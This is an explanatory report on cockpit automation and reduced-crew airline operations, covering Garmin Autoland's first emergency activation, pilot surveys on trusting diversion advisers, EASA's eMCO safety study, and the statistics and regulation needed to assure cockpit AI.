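Garmin Autoland was first certified in May 2020. According to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, but it had only one recorded use in a real emergency. That was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Its automatic radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation".

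There were two pilots on board and neither was incapacitated. According to the operator's account in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the aircraft was flying from Aspen without passengers when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically because of the cabin altitude, and the pilots decided to leave them on. The operator says they did so because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's all-or-nothing design. It says the pilots were monitoring the system and were ready to take over.

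The software could not detect that the pilots were well. In response to its false message, the tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. The Air Current reported that a recording by another pilot nearby suggests the crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. Garmin had designed the controls mainly for frightened passengers and had given less thought to the needs of a conscious pilot.

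The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though a captain may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The limit matters because Garmin and the regulators accepted lower reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems must have. They reasoned that an aircraft with nobody able to fly it would probably crash otherwise.

The same system might be a good choice for passengers and a bad one for pilots. To use invented figures, if Autoland failed on one landing in 100, it would save 99 of every 100 flights that had lost their pilots. But if a capable crew would fail on only one landing in 1,000, leaving Autoland engaged would make their risk ten times as high. The Colorado crew were in worse conditions than usual, so their own risk was presumably higher too. There is no way to tell which choice was safer, even though they landed safely,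 because they might well have done so by hand.

The crew may also have lacked information they needed to judge how far to trust Autoland. The Air Current notes that the flight manual supplement describes the system only in outline and does not mention, for instance, that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around. A pilot who expects it to go around might wait too long before taking over. Garmin says it will learn from activations like this one, and the FAA opened an investigation.

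One success is weak evidence of reliability. It would take about 300 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Garmin's test programme, which had made 800 flights in one aircraft type by the spring of 2019, provides much better evidence about the landing itself. But test pilots know what the system is doing and why they switched it on, so those flights provide little evidence about how a surprised crew would supervise it.

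The event is even weaker evidence about advice. The pilots did not compare the chosen airport with others on the screen. They could only accept the whole plan or cancel it, and nobody has reported whether they would have chosen the same airport themselves. Smart Glide would be more informative because its pilots can choose a different airport from the one it proposes. For each real engine failure, Garmin or a regulator could record the proposed airport, the airport the pilot chose and the outcome. Even a few dozen cases could be enough to learn which suggestions pilots reject and whether they are right to.

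## What pilots say in surveys and interviews

In surveys, most pilots oppose flying an airliner with a smaller crew. Pilots who would refuse to fly alone may still want software that advises on diversions in a two-pilot cockpit, though they may not trust its advice.

### Wanting an adviser

Pilots are most positive about software that helps a normal crew. The experts whom DLR interviewed for its Virtual Co-Pilot welcomed help with FOR-DEC, but they wanted people to make the final decision and carry it out. Paul and colleagues report this, citing *Pilot's Perspective on Single Pilot Operation* (Zinn, della Guardia and Albers, 2023). Tokadlı's pilots were less strict and were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible. Software that only ranks airports would meet the DLR experts' condition, but software that also enters the new route might not, depending on what they meant by execution.

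In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), Storath, Zhang and colleagues describe longer interviews that researchers in Munich held with three experienced pilots. Two flew for German airlines, and the third was a former fighter pilot who also test-flew passenger aircraft. Each pilot talked through a difficult diversion, then watched a demonstration of two mock-ups for a flight on which a passenger has a heart attack. One marked possible problems at nearby airports, and the other ranked the airports using criteria the pilot had set. Zhang later tested both ideas in the Hamburg experiment.

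The two airline pilots valued quick access to information more than a suggested decision. One thought he could choose about as well without the software, but with much more work. The pilots in the Hamburg experiment later said much the same. One of the Munich pilots had made only four or five diversions in twelve years, and doubted that pilots would turn to a tool they used only on those occasions. He wanted to use it on everyday flights too, by entering an imaginary medical emergency to see his options.

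The three pilots also named factors that the mock-ups left out, such as the medical equipment at an airport, the cost to the airline and how the passengers were feeling. One had chosen an airport partly because he was familiar with it and knew it had the facilities he needed. Software could store a list of facilities, but recording how well each pilot knows each airport would be harder.

Storath and colleagues interviewed only three pilots, too few to show what most pilots want, and present the interviews as work in progress. Pilots in larger trials have also liked such tools, and DLR (2025) reports positive feedback on the Virtual Co-Pilot from its test pilots. But pilots who volunteer to try new cockpit software probably like it more than the average pilot would. Paul and colleagues recruited from a list of pilots who had shown interest in earlier studies, and five of the 13 who gave their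 background had already taken part in DLR research.

### Trusting its advice

*The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 220 pilots, three-quarters of them airline captains or first officers. Of the pilots surveyed, 52% said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, 29% were neutral and 19% said they did not. Since 73% believed that AI can make accurate and timely decisions, at least a fifth of the pilots believed this but did not say they trusted AI to assist them.

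These answers may have little to do with diversion advisers, because the survey's introduction gave ground-proximity warning systems as an example of simple AI that crews already use. Those systems have a decades-long record and warn of one specific danger, so a pilot could trust them completely and still doubt an adviser's ranking of airports.

In the Munich interviews, Storath and colleagues asked pilots what they would do if the adviser's best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone missing from the software's data. One replied that a system with such influence on the decision had to recognise things like that. Another said that if he had to worry about missing information or miscalculations, he would not use the system at all: "Then it occupies me more than taking the decision myself." Storath and colleagues conclude that pilots want guaranteed trustworthiness and refuse to work out during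 an emergency how far to trust the system.

The refusal is reasonable, because a pilot with a dying passenger has little time to check the software. But no developer can guarantee that the system has every relevant fact, so pilots would have to learn its limits beforehand. Storath and colleagues suggest that they would do so through everyday use. That should reveal recurring faults, such as old weather reports, but is less likely to reveal gaps that rarely matter, such as the missing traffic data when Hamburg closed.

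The two airline pilots also stressed that they never trust anything blindly and always check. Experiments give reason to doubt that this habit is enough. Most of the Hamburg pilots who received recommendations overlooked the traffic despite a warning about the software's limits, and the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study shut down an engine on evidence they later called insufficient. Surveys of trust are a poor guide to over-reliance because pilots may sincerely describe how they intend to work and still behave differently in the cockpit.

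One Munich pilot gave a legal reason to follow a system's advice. If a flight ended badly, he said, a screenshot from a certified system could help him defend his decision in court. This might lead pilots to follow recommendations they doubt, and a trust questionnaire would not detect it.

### Accepting a smaller crew

Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, asked active, former and trainee commercial aeroplane pilots how willing they would be to work in a smaller crew. They analysed 125 responses to an English-language online questionnaire, 107 of them from men. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and 1.59 for single-pilot operations, a large and highly significant difference. They classed 101 of the 125 pilots (81%) as rejecting reduced-crew operations overall.

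They then looked for characteristics that were associated with acceptance. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Characteristic | Correlation with acceptance | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation | 0.32 | below 0.001 |
| Age | −0.21 | 0.021 |
| Flight experience | −0.09 | 0.345 |
| Feeling that one's job is insecure | −0.07 | 0.420 |

Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to fly in a smaller crew, but the link is moderate. Differences in trust account for about a tenth of the variation in how the pilots ranked on acceptance (the squared correlation is about 0.10), so many pilots who trust automation must still reject a smaller crew. It is also unclear whether trust leads to acceptance, since pilots who like the idea of a smaller crew may rate automation more generously. The result for age is weaker. Kranich and colleagues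 tested eight hypotheses, and a standard correction for that many tests would leave the result for trust significant but not the one for age.

Safety was the main concern in the written answers. Pilots worried about emergencies, workload and fatigue, and about losing a colleague who checks their work. Many said that automation could support a second pilot but not replace one. Those open to eMCO set conditions, including highly reliable automation, effective ground support and clear procedures. Kranich and colleagues conclude that judgements about safety drive acceptance more than career concerns do. The written answers make this plausible, but the study reports no score for perceived safety, so it cannot show how closely safety judgements and acceptance are related.

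Pilots also have jobs at stake, but the weak correlation with job insecurity is some evidence that they aren't simply protecting their own positions. This evidence is inconclusive because, with 125 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.10, which includes an effect as large as the one for age. The job-insecurity scale was also the least reliable in the study, and unreliable measurement tends to hide real relationships. A captain close to retirement may also feel secure but still want to protect the profession, as unions such as ALPA do when they argue against single-pilot operations.

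The 81% may be too high if opponents were more likely to respond. Kranich and colleagues do not say how they recruited the pilots. They report that the share differs significantly from 50%, but this test assumes a random sample. If only 60% of all pilots were opposed, but they were three times as likely to respond as other pilots, about 82% of respondents would be opposed. If pilots were evenly split, opponents would have to be about four times as likely to respond to produce a similar result. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that most pilots were opposed than that the share was 81%.

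Pilots' opinions also depend on the system they have in mind. Zinn and colleagues asked 136 pilots to rate the seriousness of a list of possible problems with single-pilot operations. The problems fell into five groups: interaction and responsibility, overload of the single pilot, the pilot's health, excessive automation, and the data connection. The researchers then presented a realistic concept for supporting the pilot and repeated the questions. The pilots now rated the problems as significantly less serious, though still serious, and their willingness to fly alone rose significantly but stayed low.

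Some of the change could come from pilots answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Still, the result suggests that part of the opposition is to flying alone without adequate help, and that a better description reduces the opposition but doesn't eliminate it. None of these pilots had flown an airliner alone with the proposed support, so their answers are predictions. Experience could make them more willing to do so, or reveal problems that the description left out.

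### Hazards that pilots notice

The largest survey covered incapacitation, sleep inertia, fatigue and toilet breaks, not decision-support systems. EASA commissioned it for its study of smaller crews. Airlines and unions distributed it in late 2023, and European pilots could also respond through an open invitation in EASA's Air Operations community. According to EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Report on pilot incapacitation management*, 6,645 pilots completed it and another 4,646 responses were incomplete. Among the 6,300 pilots with usable answers on incapacitation, 53% were captains, and the average experience was about 9,300 flight hours.

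The survey is useful for what pilots reported seeing at work. Despite its size, it cannot show how many would accept a smaller crew or trust an adviser, because the questionnaire had a box for comments but no question about either.

Of the 4,161 pilots who described an incapacitation or impairment clearly enough to classify, 39% mentioned fatigue, the most common problem, and 28% mentioned gastroenteritis, the next most common. Many of those who mentioned fatigue had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so several times. About three-quarters of pilots had experienced sleep inertia during a flight. They estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average, about half the 35 minutes that Rutten and colleagues recommend allowing. But some reported up to two hours, and a safety margin has to cover pilots who recover slowly.

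The survey is less reliable on how often events happen. On average, pilots reported taking control from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flight hours. EASA's rate for medical incapacitation is a tiny fraction of that. Pilots may have counted colleagues who were asleep or had stomach trouble, and those with a dramatic story may have been more likely to respond. Extreme answers also distort the average. One pilot's answer, equivalent to a takeover every 30 hours, accounts for about 5% of the average rate.

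Pilots may know about hazards that official records miss. EASA acknowledges that no reliable data exist on partial incapacitation, because nobody reports it systematically. A captain who notices that a colleague is slow and confused may take over without filing a report. Partly because so many pilots described fatigue, EASA's report recommends that any system for detecting incapacitation during eMCO also detect severe fatigue.

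EASA's *Solutions in relation to breaks due to physiological needs* concludes that a pilot flying alone for two and a half hours would fairly often need the toilet before the end. The pilot would then have to wake the other pilot, leave the controls unattended or hold on, and holding on can impair thinking.

EASA's project also consulted organisations, including pilots' associations, airlines, air traffic controllers, manufacturers and regulators (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). Between 8 and 11 of their experts attended each of three online workshops. The project team had planned a public closing event for at least 50 outsiders, but held a restricted one with 28 people in total. The subject had become so sensitive that EASA kept the project out of public events and asked the project team to stop promoting its website. The consultation could collect expert objections,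 but it was too small and selective to measure opinion among pilots.

Two of those objections concerned gaps in the research. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records that Juan Carlos Lozano, of the international pilots' federation IFALPA, noted that licensing rules under eMCO would still let an airline pair a captain with a first officer who had only the minimum experience. He asked the researchers to treat this as the worst case, and they said they would try. In the A350 experiment that followed, the lone pilot was usually a senior first officer, so the results may understate how hard the same failures would be for a beginner.

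Tanja Harter, of the European Cockpit Association, asked about fatigue that builds up over days, months or years. Alwin van Drongelen, one of the researchers, replied that this would be interesting to study and that pilots often call it a problem in normal operations already. Another researcher, Dorothee Fischer, had said earlier that sleep inertia can last more than 70 minutes after, for example, five nights in a row with less than six hours of sleep. That is twice the recommended allowance, and it could leave a lone pilot without a fully alert colleague for over an hour. The A320 experiment limited pilots' sleep before a single flight and did not test fatigue built up over a month. Lozano and Harter represent organisations with an interest in keeping two pilots, but researchers can test both concerns independently.

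## The safety case for flying with a smaller crew

Most pilots oppose a smaller crew, but regulators want a safety case before they decide. A safety case is a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. The manufacturer of a new fire extinguisher, for example, might claim that it is at least as good as the old one, argue that it puts out the same kinds of fire just as quickly, and offer test results as evidence.

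For a smaller crew, the claim is that flights would be at least as safe as they are with two pilots. The argument needs at least five premises:

- One pilot can handle the routine workload and stay alert.
- One pilot can handle failures and emergencies, at least until help arrives.
- Something catches the pilot's errors about as reliably as a colleague would.
- If the pilot collapses or falls asleep, something notices and the aircraft still lands safely.
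- The new systems that take over the second pilot's work are dependable.

All five have to be true. If each were 90% likely, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only 59%. The evidence also has to rule out any meaningful increase in risk, which an experiment with a few crews cannot do.

### The European study

The most thorough examination of the safety case is a study that EASA commissioned from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, which finished it in June 2025. *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), and *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) assesses single-pilot operations (SiPO).

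The researchers examined 25 eMCO scenarios, ranging from radio calls to hijackings, based on Roelen's task lists. They used the study's own simulator experiments and pilot survey, as well as earlier research.

In one scenario, a fuel leak, the pilot has to notice the loss, work out where the fuel is escaping, carry out the procedure and usually land as soon as possible. With the other pilot asleep, nobody checks these decisions. Rutten and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) can be as safe as normal flying in this scenario only if some system or procedure provides the missing cross-check.

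They reach the same conclusion, in almost the same words, for ten of the 25 scenarios. Besides fuel leaks, these include engine failures, other system malfunctions, hazardous weather and sudden airspace closures. They think software could check some predictable tasks, but that current technology cannot check every task and decision, so the lone pilot would have to check the rest. In the single-pilot report, Rutten and colleagues warn that a pilot who checks their own work can be the common cause of the errors. For example, a pilot who has misread a runway report may misread it the same way the second time.

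The scenario method is good at finding gaps, but the researchers did not estimate how often each scenario occurs or how often a colleague's check prevents an accident. A gap in a rare scenario therefore looks much like a gap in a common one, and the study cannot show how much risk eMCO would add.

The researchers were also limited by what the manufacturers disclosed. The manufacturers said that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but did not describe how these would work or how well they detect incapacitation. They also gave no details of the systems that would support the briefings before and after a rest, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how effective those systems would be. Manufacturers have good reasons to keep unfinished designs private, but equipment that outsiders cannot assess does not strengthen their safety case.

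### Hazards that a diversion adviser would not remove

Several of the hazards have little to do with choosing an airport. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues consider it unclear whether a sleeping pilot could wake up, recognise the problem and put on a mask in that time. A hijacker or violent passenger might also block the way from the rest area to the cockpit.

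Waking the resting pilot early adds to the workload of the lone pilot, who must brief a colleague while handling the emergency. A rule could ban the woken pilot from flying or making decisions for a fixed time, but the researchers expect pilots to ignore such a rule in an emergency, as many captains did in the A350 simulator. Pilots also judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may feel ready too soon.

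The researchers assume that eMCO crews will have prepared diversion plans before take-off, leaving a lone pilot little to do. They also recommend that the two pilots discuss possible airports and their weather before one of them rests. This is sensible, but a plan can go out of date during a two-hour rest, as happened in the simulator when Lisbon closed. A recommender could be good at updating the plan if it receives the new information.

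### The verdict and its limits

Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) are as safe as flying with two pilots. They name incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. EASA adds fatigue and toilet breaks, and limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* applies EASA's conclusion to one-pilot crews in general, but EASA wrote it about eMCO. The separate report on single-pilot operations concludes that several significant issues must be solved first, including incapacitation, cross-checking and the data link to any ground station.

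Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) have not been shown to be as safe as current two-pilot operations, which does not mean they are less safe. Applicants still cannot get approval for now, because they have to prove equivalence. The verdict could change if a manufacturer produced good evidence about a new cockpit.

The study did not test a recommender. The A350 pilots compared airports without software that ranked them, so their mistakes do not show how often pilots with such software would make mistakes. The study also did not test any of the manufacturers' planned eMCO systems, and none of its experiments had one pilot fly from take-off to landing. The single-pilot report is a literature review. It lists Dao and colleagues' evaluation of NASA's planner in its bibliography but does not discuss the results.

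### When the only pilot collapses

Pilots are fairly good at noticing when a colleague is incapacitated. In a 1971 study, pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues use this performance as the standard for any replacement, and found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can measure blinking and eyelid closure, but may be unreliable in difficult light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. A button that the pilot has to press at intervals, like the device in a train cab, could interrupt other tasks or raise false alarms.

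Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the crew would find out after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a second pilot would take. They might also fail to notice that a pilot who is still talking is confused. Some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Subtle incapacitation may be common. Pilots in EASA's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or about three times every two years for someone who flies 800 hours a year. At that rate, many of the cases were probably mild. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues assume that the answers include severe fatigue.

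American records from 1980 to 1989 show how much a second pilot matters when a pilot is seriously incapacitated. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The figures come from accident data, which may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time to land, but the contrast is still hard to explain without the second pilot.

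A rough calculation shows how good a replacement would have to be. Aviation doctors use a "1% rule", which lets a pilot fly in a crew of two if the chance of incapacitation within a year is no more than about 1%. That is roughly one in a million per hour. The usual reasoning behind the rule assumes that a tenth of flying time is in critical phases near the ground, and that one in 100 incapacitations in those phases leads to a fatal accident despite the second pilot. The risk per flight hour is then

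1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion.

If the pilot is alone on board and nothing else can land the aircraft, nearly every total incapacitation is fatal, and the risk rises from about one in a billion to about one in a million. To bring it back down, the backup system would have to save the aircraft in 999 of every 1,000 cases. The requirement for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) is easier to meet, because the aircraft is cruising on autopilot and another pilot is on board.

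According to Rutten and colleagues, a single-pilot airliner would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly, then complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. An aircraft that can do all this hardly needs a pilot for routine flying. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. Having to make a sudden hard decision after a long period of monitoring is a bad combination, and the researchers say its effects are not yet well understood.

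The same software might rank airports for a healthy pilot and choose one if the pilot is incapacitated. Nobody could then reject a bad choice, so the ranking would have to meet a much higher standard than if it were only advice.

### What a recommender adds to the argument

EASA includes decision aids for the pilot among the measures that eMCO would need. A diversion recommender mainly supports the premise that one pilot can handle emergencies, since it saves the pilot from collecting information. It should not also count towards the premise about catching errors, because the software and the pilot are not independent checks on each other.

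If the pilot follows the software's advice by default, an error gets through when the advice is wrong and the pilot accepts it:

P(uncaught error) = P(wrong advice) × P(pilot accepts it, given that it is wrong).

The rate of uncaught errors is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of its wrong recommendations that pilots accept. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software puts an unsuitable airport first in one diversion in 100 and pilots accept 60% of those recommendations. The result is six uncaught errors in 1,000 diversions (0.01 × 0.6). If pilots without software would choose an unsuitable airport in 5% of diversions, treating the two error rates as independent would give one uncaught error in 2,000 diversions (0.01 × 0.05), a twelfth of the first estimate.

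A figure of 60% is not extreme, given that six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations in the Hamburg experiment chose Hanover without considering traffic. Two other reasons to expect a high share are that the software and the pilot may rely on the same out-of-date runway report, and that a situation unusual enough to mislead the software may also be hard for the pilot.

To reduce uncaught errors to one in 1,000 diversions, designers could make the software more accurate or help pilots catch more of its mistakes. If the software is wrong once in 100 times, pilots could accept no more than 10% of the wrong recommendations. If pilots went on accepting 60%, the software could be wrong only once in about 600 diversions. Nothing in the experiments on training or display design suggests that pilots would get close to 10%, so improving the software looks more promising. The calculation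 leaves out cases where pilots reject good advice and pick a worse airport, which would add to the total.

The recommender could still be useful. In the example, pilots without it choose badly 5% of the time, or 50 times in 1,000, so even six errors in 1,000 would be a large improvement if pilots using it rarely rejected good advice.

The check may work better in reverse, with the pilot choosing an airport first and the software then looking for problems such as a closed runway or too little fuel. If the pilot chose badly 5% of the time and the software missed a tenth of those errors, a bad choice would get through 0.5% of the time. That is not much better than the rate in the first example, but the errors are more likely to be independent, because fatigue, distraction or an earlier commitment to Lisbon would not affect a computer comparing an airport with a list of closures. This is also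 closer to the cross-checking function recommended for ten scenarios in the European study. However, pilots who know the software will check their choice may take less care over it.

### How many trials would be enough

A safety case would need measured rates instead of these invented ones, and small rates take many trials to establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives the "rule of three", which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures.

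In the 1980s, a second pilot took over safely on 51 airline flights, which by this rule implies a failure rate below about 6% for that safeguard. If 20 pilots each used an assistant once without an uncaught error, the true rate of such errors could still be up to 15%. Most of the cockpit trials had about 20 pilots or fewer. The table shows how many trials stronger claims would require.

| Claimed rate of uncaught errors | Trials needed if no errors occur | Trials needed if one error occurs |
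|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The trials also have to be independent and varied. Three hundred pilots who each fly ten diversions do not provide 3,000 independent trials, because a pilot who trusts the software too much on one flight will probably do so on the next. Replaying the Hamburg closure 3,000 times would provide evidence about missing traffic data but not about old weather reports.

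Developers could use fewer simulator flights by measuring the software's error rate separately from how often pilots accept its errors. They could run the software without pilots on 1,800 recorded diversions and ask experts which airports were suitable. If the software made no errors, its true error rate would probably be below about one in 600. They could then show one wrong recommendation to each of 100 pilots. If 50 accepted it, the true acceptance rate would probably be below 60%. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of about one in 1,000 on how often the software would err and the pilot would accept the error. This would take 100 simulator flights instead of 3,000. Both limits would hold with at least 90% confidence, slightly less than before.

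Researchers will find it hard to choose which wrong recommendations to show pilots in a study. If the software made no errors in testing, they would have to invent some, and pilots might find these easier or harder to spot than the errors the software would make in actual use.

The rate that developers would have to match is also unclear, because the simulator experiments by NASA and EASA were too small to measure how often two-pilot crews choose an unsuitable airport. If crews do so once in 50 diversions, a claim of one in 1,000 is far stricter than equivalence requires. Measuring how often two-pilot crews make this error on the same flights would therefore be as useful as another trial of an assistant.

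Normal airline flights could supply some of the data. EASA wants proof that new cockpit technology benefits two-pilot operations before the agency considers a smaller crew. During those operations, an airline could log which diversion airport a recommender proposed and where the crew went. Diversions are rare for any one pilot, but a large fleet would have many over several years. The log would have to record one pilot's choice before the other pilot commented on it. Otherwise, the airline would credit the software with catching errors that the other pilot had caught.

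### Where the rules stand

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to have large aeroplanes approved for eMCO, according to Travel Tomorrow. An EASA official explained in Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) that the agency then planned to proceed in two stages. Pilots on ordinary flights could first sleep in a bunk while a colleague flew alone. If that proved safe, airlines could eventually cut long-haul crews from three or four pilots to two.

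In January 2025, before the study was complete, EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The agency now wants to concentrate on a "smart cockpit" for normal crews, which would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and protect against security threats. A fully revised European safety plan, which may show how much priority eMCO still has, is due around the end of 2026 and would apply from 2027 (EASA, 2025, *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)*).

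The European project EvoFLIGHT aims to develop cockpit assistance for both normal crews and lone pilots. CORDIS lists missing cross-checks and incapacitation among the risks the project will address. These are the right problems to work on, but the project has not yet produced results.

The United States still requires two airline pilots, and the FAA has become stricter with small jets by ending the Citation exemptions. In *RCO Update*, an article for the pilots' union ALPA, Francis (2025) reports that 190 House members and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. The union also says it secured wording in the budget process against spending federal money to advance smaller airline crews.

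EASA once sent the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) a working paper on the steps towards eMCO and single-pilot operations, according to Travel Tomorrow. But Francis reports that nobody submitted a paper in favour of eMCO at ICAO's 2025 Assembly. ALPA's president credits the unions' preparation for this. The European verdict a few months earlier may have mattered at least as much, since it left supporters with little evidence to present.

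### Assurance for cockpit AI

EASA is separately writing rules for AI in aviation, which bear on the assumption that the new systems are dependable. Engineers can trace ordinary flight software back to written requirements and test it against them. The developer of a learned model has to provide other evidence, for example about its training data and its performance across the conditions in which pilots will use it.

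EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards of assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works with them. The consultation closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* (2026) schedules a decision on the general standards for 2027 and rules for particular parts of aviation from 2027 onwards.

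A diversion recommender that uses AI would fit the first proposal, because a person makes the choice. Software that picks an airport when the pilot is incapacitated seems closer to what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation. EASA added Level 3 to its guidance in a June 2026 concept paper, but the November proposal does not cover it. Single-pilot airliners would therefore depend on rules that are further from completion than the rules for recommenders.

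Meeting an assurance standard could show that wrong advice is rare, but that is only one factor in the calculation. To find out whether pilots reject the wrong advice that remains, developers have to test pilots with it. The human-factors part of the rules could require such tests, and the experiments on over-reliance are a good reason to require them.

At a conference in Cologne in September 2026, the regulator EASA presented ten AI systems selected from 50 entries. One of them, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews can trace the software's reasoning. Pointing out uncertainty is promising because it could alert a pilot to facts the software has not checked. But the conference audience chose the winners by vote, and Ryan reports no results on how pilots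 perform with the system.

### What manufacturers and unions argue

The manufacturers' best argument is about rest, since pilots already fall asleep in the cockpit. Airbus says new technology would let crews organise their cockpit time better during the cruise. A pilot who has slept in a bunk might well be more alert for landing than one who has dozed in a seat.

Unions reply that tired crews need better rest rules. An ALPA lawyer quoted by Francis made this argument against Airbus's claim that having one pilot fly the A350 during cruise would help with fatigue in other parts of the world. Stricter rest rules would avoid the hazards of solo flying, but airlines would have to pay for more pilots or fly less, and some countries might not adopt the rules. In the European study, Rutten and colleagues agreed that eMCO would give pilots more opportunities to sleep, but could not say whether they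 would end up better rested. In the study's A320 experiment, the captains who stayed awake became very sleepy, so the benefit to one pilot may be partly offset by fatigue in the other.

Unions also argue that the real motive is money. Juan Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association calls the push for eMCO "commercially driven" in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. EASA did list lower operating costs as one reason for the idea in its own paper to ICAO, though a commercial motive does not make a proposal unsafe.

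The savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues found that, if the legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same, eMCO would leave most categories of airline cost unchanged and add the cost of new systems, procedures and training. Airlines might save money if regulators relaxed those limits for eMCO, but the researchers found no sign of plans to do so. Relaxing them would also take away some of the extra rest that manufacturers present as the benefit of eMCO.

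*Safety Starts With 2*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), goes further and says that decades of research show the risks outweigh any economic benefit. The European study does not support a claim that strong, because it did not measure the added risk. The federation's argument about training is stronger. First officers learn to be captains by flying alongside them, and an airline that flew with single pilots would need another way to give them that experience. Simulators could provide part of it, but probably not the years of ordinary flights on which captains now build their judgement.

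Both sides say they welcome new technology in the cockpit, but they disagree about what should happen if it works. If a diversion adviser, a pilot monitor and better automation made two-pilot flights measurably safer, a manufacturer could in principle use that improvement to offset removing a pilot from part of the flight, because EASA defines equivalence by comparison with today's crews. Unions want to keep both the second pilot and the improvement. More simulator trials could show how large the improvement is, but regulators would still have to decide whether any of it may be used to offset a smaller crew.

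In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for some years because regulators do not support smaller crews. Airbus could still use parts of that work in two-pilot cockpits, where EASA wants to see the technology first.
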